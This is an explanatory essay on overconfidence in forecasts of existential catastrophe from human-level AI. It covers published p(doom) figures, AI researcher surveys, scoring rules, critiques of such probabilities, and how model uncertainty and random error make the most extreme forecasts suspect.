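# Overconfidence in forecasts of what human-level AI will bring, and how to weigh the extreme ones

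## Forecasts of what human-level AI will bring, and what overconfidence means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers, executives and professional forecasters disagree widely about what it would bring. Some are nearly certain that it will destroy humanity, while others are nearly certain that nothing of the kind will happen. A large group in between expects great changes and puts the probability of disaster between a few percent and 50 percent.

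Outcome forecasts concern what human-level AI will lead to rather than when it will arrive, but many published probabilities combine the two. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives this century and a 50% chance that catastrophe follows soon after if it does. Ignoring other routes to an AI disaster, the chance of catastrophe this century is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A colleague who sees only a 20% chance of arrival will report 10%, even if the two agree entirely about outcomes.

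Forecasts also depend on how human-level AI is defined. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both versions are stricter than the definition above because they include physical work and cost. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart.

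Most of the argument is about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control to AI. Its permanence distinguishes it from other disasters. Europe recovered from the Black Death, for example, even though the plague killed about a third of its people.

### The range of published forecasts

People in the field call their probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Herb Scribner, September 2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, near the top of the range. A year earlier, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%, and Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, at above 80%.

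The conditions attached to the estimates start to matter among the lower ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Scribner lists Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, at 10% to 20% as of August 2026.

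At the low end, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100. Grey and Segerie list Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%. According to Scribner, however, LeCun regards any number as a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

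Some forecasts focus on how much AI will change society rather than on whether it will end in doom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a standing panel of experts whose median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a large change to society, but it is compatible with everyone surviving.

These lists need some care because several entries are second-hand and give no date or time horizon, and "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or loss of control to others. These differences probably explain much of the spread among the middle estimates, but they seem unlikely to explain the gap between the extremes. Yampolskiy's 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1 in favor of doom, and LeCun's 0.01% means odds of 9,999 to 1 against it, so their odds differ by a factor of about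 100 million.

### What AI researchers answer when asked

Lists of famous names over-represent people with striking opinions, and surveys partly correct for this. In November 2026, Tim Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But people can favor that policy while disagreeing widely about how likely disaster is.

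The longest-running source of probabilities is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Its 2024 round drew answers from 1,580 researchers, and the headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For the previous round, in October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace and colleagues published those results in a journal article in October 2025.

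In one survey question, respondents assumed that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for extremely bad was 5% and the mean 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Very few respondents took positions like those at either end of the public debate. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad to 68% of respondents, but 48% of these net optimists still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

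Each researcher also answered one of three more direct questions about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team assigned the wordings at random:

- With no time limit, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- With a limit of a hundred years, 41% did.
- With human inability to control AI named as the cause, 51% did.

The usual summary is that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on how the question is worded, see at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

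The 51% is a little odd, because losing control of AI and dying out as a result is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median answer was 10% in the group that saw the narrower question and 5% in the group that saw the broader one. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine. These medians are best treated as uncertain by a factor of two from wording alone.

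The mean and median of a survey can also differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for researchers' answers to the question without a time limit. A minority of very high answers raises the mean, so either figure is a fair description of the same 1,321 answers. The event in the title took place at Harvard, and its audience gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the discussion began. People who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction don't represent a wider group, and the comparison shows how much selection can change a figure.

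Critics have suspected that selection also explains the results of the survey of researchers, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 15% response rate left room for bias, but the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most telling check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it is unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the result.

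The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and finds little existential concern in the replies. This need not contradict the findings above. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already here.

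Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, which does not make them good at forecasting it. Their survey does show, however, that the field's default view is neither confidence that AI will be safe nor confidence that it will end in disaster.

### Credence, calibration and scoring

Hinton, who had given an estimate of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That is a fair description of where the numbers come from, because no one has a record of past human-level AIs from which to count disasters. The figures are credences, which are probabilities that measure how strongly a person believes a claim. A person can hold a credence about an event that will happen once or never, and people often act on such credences when they buy insurance or plan for a war.

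A single probability estimate is hard to check, but a large set of them can be compared with how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match those frequencies, so that, for example, about 80% of the things they give an 80% chance happen. Someone whose 99% claims come true only 70% of the time is poorly calibrated, and specifically overconfident.

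Calibration alone is a weak standard. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning, be perfectly calibrated and help nobody. Statisticians therefore use scoring rules, which turn each forecast and its result into a penalty and so take account of both calibration and informativeness. The two most common are:

- **The Brier score:** the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
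- **The logarithmic score:** minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Lower is better on both.

| Probability given to the expected result | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

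Raising a forecast from 70% to 99% improves the forecaster's score a little if the forecast is right and worsens it a lot if it is wrong. Under the logarithmic score, a person has to be right about ten times for every miss before 99% scores better than 70%. A wrong forecast of exactly 0% or 100% receives an infinite penalty under this score, which is one reason careful forecasters avoid those numbers.

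Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect the best score by reporting their true credence. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true credence is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70% and about 0.29 from reporting 99%. Some plausible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the plain gap between probability and result, without the squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

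### What "overconfidence" means

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy showed that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, like a student who expects 90 on an exam and gets 70. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above other people, as when most drivers in a room rate themselves better than the median driver. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are correct.

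The distinction matters in practice because a person can show one kind of overconfidence without the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores while wrongly believing that they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks the pattern reverses. So a forecaster's modest manner is poor evidence of how certain they are. A researcher may sincerely think several colleagues are better forecasters and still give a prediction a 99% probability.

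For probability forecasts, the relevant kind of overconfidence is overprecision, which means stating probabilities that are closer to 0 or 1, or ranges that are narrower, than one's accuracy supports. A forecaster is overconfident in this sense if their 99% claims come true 70% of the time, or if their 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time.

The definition of overconfidence applies to optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance is giving its absence 99.9%. By the measure in the table, that is more extreme than a 99% forecast of catastrophe, although the small number sounds more cautious. If each forecaster turns out wrong, the one who said 0.1% has a logarithmic penalty of 6.9 and the one who said 99% has a penalty of 4.6.

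A very low probability can still be reasonable. Most of the specific disasters a person could invent deserve far less than 0.1%, and raising them all to 10% out of modesty would be a mistake. A forecaster's 0.1% forecasts are overconfident if the events happen more than about once in a thousand times, and their 99% forecasts are overconfident if the events fail to happen more than about once in a hundred.

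## Judging confidence before the outcome is known

Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can check forecasts of what it will bring against results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same difficulty for forecasts of its arrival, and adds two more. A forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by a given date, but poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. There is also no evidence yet about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting.

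Some critics conclude that probabilities of AI catastrophe mean little or nothing. If they are right, calling a 95% forecast too high also makes little sense.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a detailed version of this criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without asking for evidence. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of where it came from. They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic, and think each fails for AI catastrophe.

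Forecasters usually justify a probability with past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have tried reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

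A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted model. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. In AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics, and no comparable theory exists for either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, but those estimates don't help predict loss of control.

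The remaining method is subjective estimation, in which the forecaster weighs everything informally and states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this lets the forecaster avoid explaining the estimate, but that good judgment would still need past cases or a theory to work from. Their main evidence is the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A quarter of the participating AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, and their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

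The argument shows that these estimates are weakly grounded, but they could still contain some information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Several poor comparisons and a partial understanding of the technology can still make some numbers more reasonable than others. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about how likely the same unprecedented event is. A reader's comment under the essay makes a similar point, that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides.

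### Whether a record on other questions helps

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would arrive within a year, the record would not make the claim more believable. Skill at predicting elections depends on polls, past elections and quick feedback, and none of these exists for the first arrival of human-level AI.

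Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is undetectable. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster does slightly worse, and only on the few questions where the true probability is under 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the better forecaster will have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

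Checking a forecaster on rare events alone can reveal exaggerated probabilities with far fewer questions than checking on a mix of rare and ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, we would expect about three to happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred comparable questions could expose the exaggeration, but it is hard to find that many that resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to matter.

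Narayanan and Kapoor then say that if one trusts any of these estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. This is also a little odd, since it assumes that some of that skill carries over to these estimates.

### What a credence can still do

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the broader objection that a probability of doom cannot be wrong about the world, because a forecast of 30% is compatible with AI going well or badly. The essay also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description leads to a different probability, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to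 use.

The claim that a single outcome cannot show a probability forecast to be wrong is more convincing for middling forecasts than for extreme ones. No single outcome strictly refutes even a 30% forecast of rain, but outcomes still count as evidence. If one person gives catastrophe a 95% probability, another gives it 5%, and the forecast period ends safely, the second person gave that outcome 19 times as much probability as the first. That is substantial evidence about whose view was better, although it arrives too late to help with the decision.

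Before the outcome is known, people can at least check whether a person's credences are coherent, meaning that the probabilities fit together. Suppose one person held both of the conflicting medians from the survey of AI researchers, 10% for extinction through loss of control and 5% for extinction from AI by any route. They should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the narrower outcome happens, and to sell for $5 a ticket worth $100 if the broader one does. They would then lose at least $5 whatever happened, because they would owe $100 whenever they were due $100. The bets could not be settled after extinction, but they show that no one could sensibly act on both credences. The test can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether 95% or 5% is the better estimate, since either can belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

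The stronger reply is that decisions involve credences whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of *p*/2 × $1 trillion, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that weighs expected costs and refuses to pay is acting as if the chance is lower than that. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability, by funding several approaches and starting with cheap, reversible steps. This is sensible, but deciding how much to spend still requires at least a rough view of the risk.

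In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends numerical probabilities mainly as a clear way to talk. He notes that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people planning a Mars mission would want to know which. He also denies that people who state a probability are claiming to know much. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

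Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would rather have forecasters report missing evidence separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides still unseen. A forecaster could split an opinion about AI in the same way, into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A 25% probability is compatible with a split of 25%, 75% and 0%, but also with one of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both splits have the same one-to-three ratio of evidence for and against, but they would mean very different things to a policymaker.

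Lohn's method is useful for examining how much evidence lies behind an extreme forecast. A 95% credence in catastrophe could come from overwhelming evidence, or from assigning 0.95% to catastrophe, 0.05% against it and 99% to ignorance. Someone in the second position who reports 95% is coherent, but has based almost the whole answer on a tiny amount of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object to using these particular probabilities in public policy, and they have largely kept to that position. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In it they describe what they see as the median outcome, say they cannot be certain of it, and do not try to attach probabilities. In May 2026 they wrote that precautionary restrictions on AI can be justified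 but need a stronger case than other policies, and that governments should first invest in making society more resilient to misuse. A median outcome is still a forecast, and without a probability it is harder to judge later how confident they were.

### How disagreement can prove overconfidence in advance

None of this shows whether a particular 95% forecast is too high. But we can sometimes prove, without knowing the outcome, that a group of forecasters is overconfident.

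Suppose 100 people estimate the probability that human-level AI will lead to catastrophe, and 50 say 95% while the other 50 say 5%. Each person is then 95% confident in one answer or the other, so if the group were well calibrated, about five of them would be wrong. But half the group will be wrong whatever happens, either the 50 who said 95% or the 50 who said 5%.

It is usually hard to judge calibration from one event, because people who all give the same forecast are right or wrong together. If a hundred forecasters each give rain a 95% chance and the day stays dry, they may have been unlucky. But if a group is split evenly between confident forecasts of opposite outcomes, its accuracy will be 50% whatever happens, so bad luck can't explain its overconfidence.

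The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. Each of the 100 people expects a penalty of about 0.05, but the group's average penalty will be about 0.45 whichever outcome occurs, because the half who are right get 0.0025 and the half who are wrong get 0.9025. The group is therefore certain to do worse than if everyone had claimed no knowledge and said 50%, which would have given an average of 0.25.

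The camps need not be equal in size. If 80 people say 95% and 20 say 5%, at most 80% of the group can be right, which is short of the 95% their confidence implies. The proof fails once the smaller camp shrinks to 5% of the group, because the larger camp could then be right exactly as often as everyone claimed. Disagreement from a few eccentrics therefore can't prove that a whole profession is overconfident.

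### Carlini's forecasting exercise

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies machine-learning security, collected real forecasts that show the same pattern. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked his readers roughly 30 questions on topics such as the value of the leading AI companies, robots that do laundry, and catastrophes caused by AI. About half were yes-or-no questions that asked for a probability. The rest asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

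Three months later, Carlini (2025) analyzed the answers. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a recognized programming contest. For 90% of the ranges to contain the true answer, some number had to lie inside 90% of them. But the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half the respondents could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. Respondents were free to give ranges as wide as "0 to 100".

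Readers were similarly confident on other questions. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while one more cautious person answered $2 billion to $20 trillion. Carlini described the overconfidence as consistent across the questions, and found it both in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought AI was a fad. In his more detailed comments, however, he thought the ranges were fairly wide on how far freely available models would lag behind the best ones, and he praised the forecasts about which type of neural network would dominate.

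The answers on AI-caused disasters are the closest to outcome forecasts, and the respondents with the most alarming expectations there were not the most certain. Everyone whose range reached a million deaths or a trillion dollars in damage appeared to have included zero as well. But Carlini's respondents were readers of his website who chose to take part, so the exercise cannot show how common overconfidence is among AI researchers or the public.

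Carlini had not graded any answers when he published the analysis. He hoped to start in 2026 with any questions whose answers were clear by then, and planned to send participants yearly reminders of their forecasts until 2030. The finding about the programming question does not depend on the grading. He advised keeping very wide error bars. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he wrote that he would not be surprised if, within about five years, models surpassed human experts at most intellectual work, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

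### What the proof leaves open

A group can be overconfident even though some of its members are not. Suppose 50 geologists are 95% sure that a well will strike water, and 50 dowsers are 95% sure that it will not. The group as a whole is certain to be overconfident, but the geologists may have excellent evidence and a long record of being right about 95% of the time when they are this sure. The dowsers' disagreement doesn't weaken that evidence. In the same way, someone who is 95% sure of AI catastrophe can accept the proof that the two camps together are overconfident and reply that the overconfidence is in the other camp.

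Identifying which individuals are overconfident takes further evidence, such as a flaw in their argument or a poor record on related questions. In a small example from Carlini, some readers' ranges for the programming contest ended below 50%, although he believed an existing model would already have beaten half the field. Those readers had probably missed a fact, and he could say so without comparing them with anyone else. A person with no such reason to think their own camp is better informed is in a weaker position than the geologists. How far they should then move toward the other side is a separate problem.

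A more serious objection is that the two camps may be answering different questions. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if human-level AI arrives this century, but the chance of its arrival at only 5%. Their overall probability is just under 5%, so a person who reports 5% for the century may hold exactly the same view. Both can be right, so the proof fails in this case.

The objection weakens the argument when the argument relies on numbers from interviews, but it is less effective against the most extreme forecasts. A 99.99% chance of catastrophe given human-level AI is consistent with an overall chance of 0.01% only if human-level AI itself has about a 0.01% chance of arriving, and few people in the debate think its chance is that low.

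People also disagree when they are all asked the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Lohn thinks imprecise terms explain some of the disagreement, but he also cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. But the proof cannot show that these two groups are overconfident, because both thought survival more likely than extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, both will have favored the correct outcome.

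## Why the most extreme predictions are often the most confident

People call a forecast "extreme" for several reasons. It may give an outcome a probability near 0 or 1, as Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Andreessen's 0% do. It may be far from other forecasts. Or it may concern a radical outcome, such as human extinction or the end of all disease.

If "extreme" means a probability near 0 or 1, the most extreme forecasts are the most confident by definition. But a forecast can be unusual without being confident. Someone who gives catastrophe a 40% chance when their colleagues all say 1% is far from the consensus but less certain than any of them. Forecasters can also take a radical outcome seriously without expecting it, as the median AI researcher did in giving a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

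Unusual forecasts tend to be confident partly because of arithmetic. A probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so if the average forecast is 30%, anyone more than 60 percentage points away from it must be above 90%. But if the average is 1%, someone can be 50 points away, at 51%, and still be almost as unsure as possible.

The rest of the link between extreme predictions and confidence comes from what a forecaster has to do to reach a probability near 0 or 1. Temperament and publicity also push some people toward the extremes, but the reasons below would apply even to a forecaster with no personal stake in the answer.

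### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that readers should not simply adopt this number, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

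*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". In their example, the reader sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Those two numbers multiply to one in a million. The reader's probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance that the argument or model behind a forecast is itself mistaken is called model uncertainty.

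Model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind a forecast is flawed, lowers very high forecasts and raises very low ones. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that implies a 99% chance of AI catastrophe, is 85% sure that it is sound, and would put the chance at 20% if it isn't. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 87%. Suppose an optimist has an argument that implies a one-in-a-million chance, thinks there is a 2% chance that it is flawed, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it is. The overall probability is then about 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is a thousand times what the argument implied.

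Forecasts in the middle hardly move. If the pessimist's argument had implied 40% instead of 99%, the result would have been 37%.

Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flaw in an argument doesn't cancel out when the argument gives an extreme probability, even though a flaw could have erred in either direction, because there is almost no room on one side. If an argument gives one in a billion, practically any other answer is higher. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, using an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. Someone who knows nothing else about the election would start at 50% and move away from it only because the model is evidence. A bug in the model weakens that evidence, so they should end up closer to 50%. He then imagines an insane person who hallucinates an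 angel announcing the same odds. Nobody would accept that figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence on how likely a serious argument is to be flawed, which is hard to estimate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so this is closer to a minimum for the share of flawed papers. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

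A calculation can also be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated from the physics of cooling that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Kelvin's kind of mistake is more worrying for forecasts about AI, because checking his calculations more carefully would not have exposed it.

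The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York shows how a risk estimate can be lower than its reasoning can support. Physicists had put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, though, so a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean its conclusion is wrong.

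The most extreme AI forecasts leave very little room for error compared with these rates. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% because of an argument that would make it certain if sound, and would otherwise say 20%, they can allow only a one-in-8,000 chance that the argument is flawed. A forecast of 0.01% is a little less demanding. If a sound argument would rule catastrophe out and the forecaster would otherwise say 5%, the chance of a flaw can be as high as one in 500. Given the record of published science, even that is a lot to expect of an argument about future technology and politics.

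The result depends heavily on what the forecaster would believe if the argument failed. A pessimist who thinks catastrophe would still be 90% likely, because several other things could go wrong, only comes down from 99% to 98%. This position is coherent, but the pessimist then needs to justify the 90% separately.

### Several arguments, or only one

Forecasters can also make a very confident conclusion more robust by supporting it with several independent arguments. Ord and colleagues cite a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. The two first argued that any black holes produced there would evaporate. They then argued that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, which would make natural ones detectable by their effects. Finally, they used the long lives of certain stars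 to show that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

Each additional argument helps only if it could still hold when the others fail. If our pessimist had two unrelated arguments, each with a 15% chance of being flawed and each enough, if sound, to imply 99%, both would fail only about 2% of the time. The overall probability would then be 97%. But if both arguments depended on the assumption that, for example, advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own, a mistake about that would undermine both, and the second argument would add much less.

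Even several good arguments rarely justify extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion) that a particle collider would cause a disaster. The collider has since run safely, but that is little evidence for the figure, because it would very probably have run safely even if the risk had been one in a million. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a person who is 99% sure of an argument can let it reduce a probability by a factor of a hundred at most.

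A forecaster who gives an outcome a very small probability must also give each way it could happen a probability no larger than that. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, but also sees a 1% chance that a government will give an AI system control of its nuclear weapons and a 1% chance that doing so would cause a catastrophe. That route alone has a one-in-10,000 chance, a hundred times their figure for all routes combined. People can easily state a tiny number without checking it against routes like this one.

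The most confident forecasts therefore tend to come from people who commit to a single model. Someone who gives weight to several models averages their answers, which gives a probability near 0 or 1 only if nearly all the weight is on models that agree. Alexander gives the example of a creationist who calculated a one in 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶ chance that a living cell assembled itself by accident, and concluded that God's existence was correspondingly certain. Alexander thinks the arithmetic was probably right. The creationist had left out the possibility that the model of random assembly did not describe how life began.

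### Random error and the most extreme forecaster

A second reason applies even if every forecaster reasons well on average. When people turn what they know into a probability, the result varies somewhat from day to day and from person to person. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used a model of this random error to explain why some psychologists had found that people were generally overconfident and others that they were too cautious. Erev et al. reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they analyzed it.

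Random mistakes can make a forecaster's most extreme predictions look overconfident, even if the forecaster has no bias toward certainty. Suppose the evidence supports 80% on a thousand questions and 99% on a hundred others, but the forecaster swaps the two numbers on a random tenth of each group. The 99% forecasts then include 100 questions that deserved 80% and 90 that deserved 99%. Only about 89% of these events will happen, so the forecaster looks overconfident. Yet the average forecast on the hundred questions that deserved 99% is about 97%, which looks slightly underconfident. The 99% forecasts come out too high because many more questions could be pushed up to 99% by mistake than could be pushed down from it.

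The same thing happens when people pick out the most extreme of many forecasters. Suppose a hundred people have evidence that supports the same 20% chance of catastrophe, but each reports it with some random error. We can measure the errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale 50% is 0, 99% is about 4.6 and 1% is about −4.6. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, the highest of the hundred forecasts will typically be around 75% and the lowest around 2%. An observer might take these two people for the leaders of opposing camps, although they don't disagree about the evidence.

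Real forecasters do have different evidence and different views, so only some of the spread is error. A simple way to allow for both is to assume that the probabilities people's evidence supports follow a bell curve in log-odds, and that each person's report adds an independent error that is equally likely to go either way. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the same mathematics to describe how a person should adjust for missing information. The best estimate of what lies behind a report is then

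*m* + *c*(*x* − *m*),

where *x* is the reported log-odds, *m* is the center of the group, and *c* is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences rather than error. Because *c* is below 1, the estimate always shrinks toward the center.

Suppose the center is 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds, and that real differences and error contribute equally to the variance, so *c* is one half. A forecast of 99% is 4.6 in log-odds, and halfway between that and the center is 1.2, or about 77%. A forecast of 0.01% rises to about 0.33%, while a forecast of 20% falls only to 14%. If error accounts for just a fifth of the variance, the 99% forecast falls to 96%.

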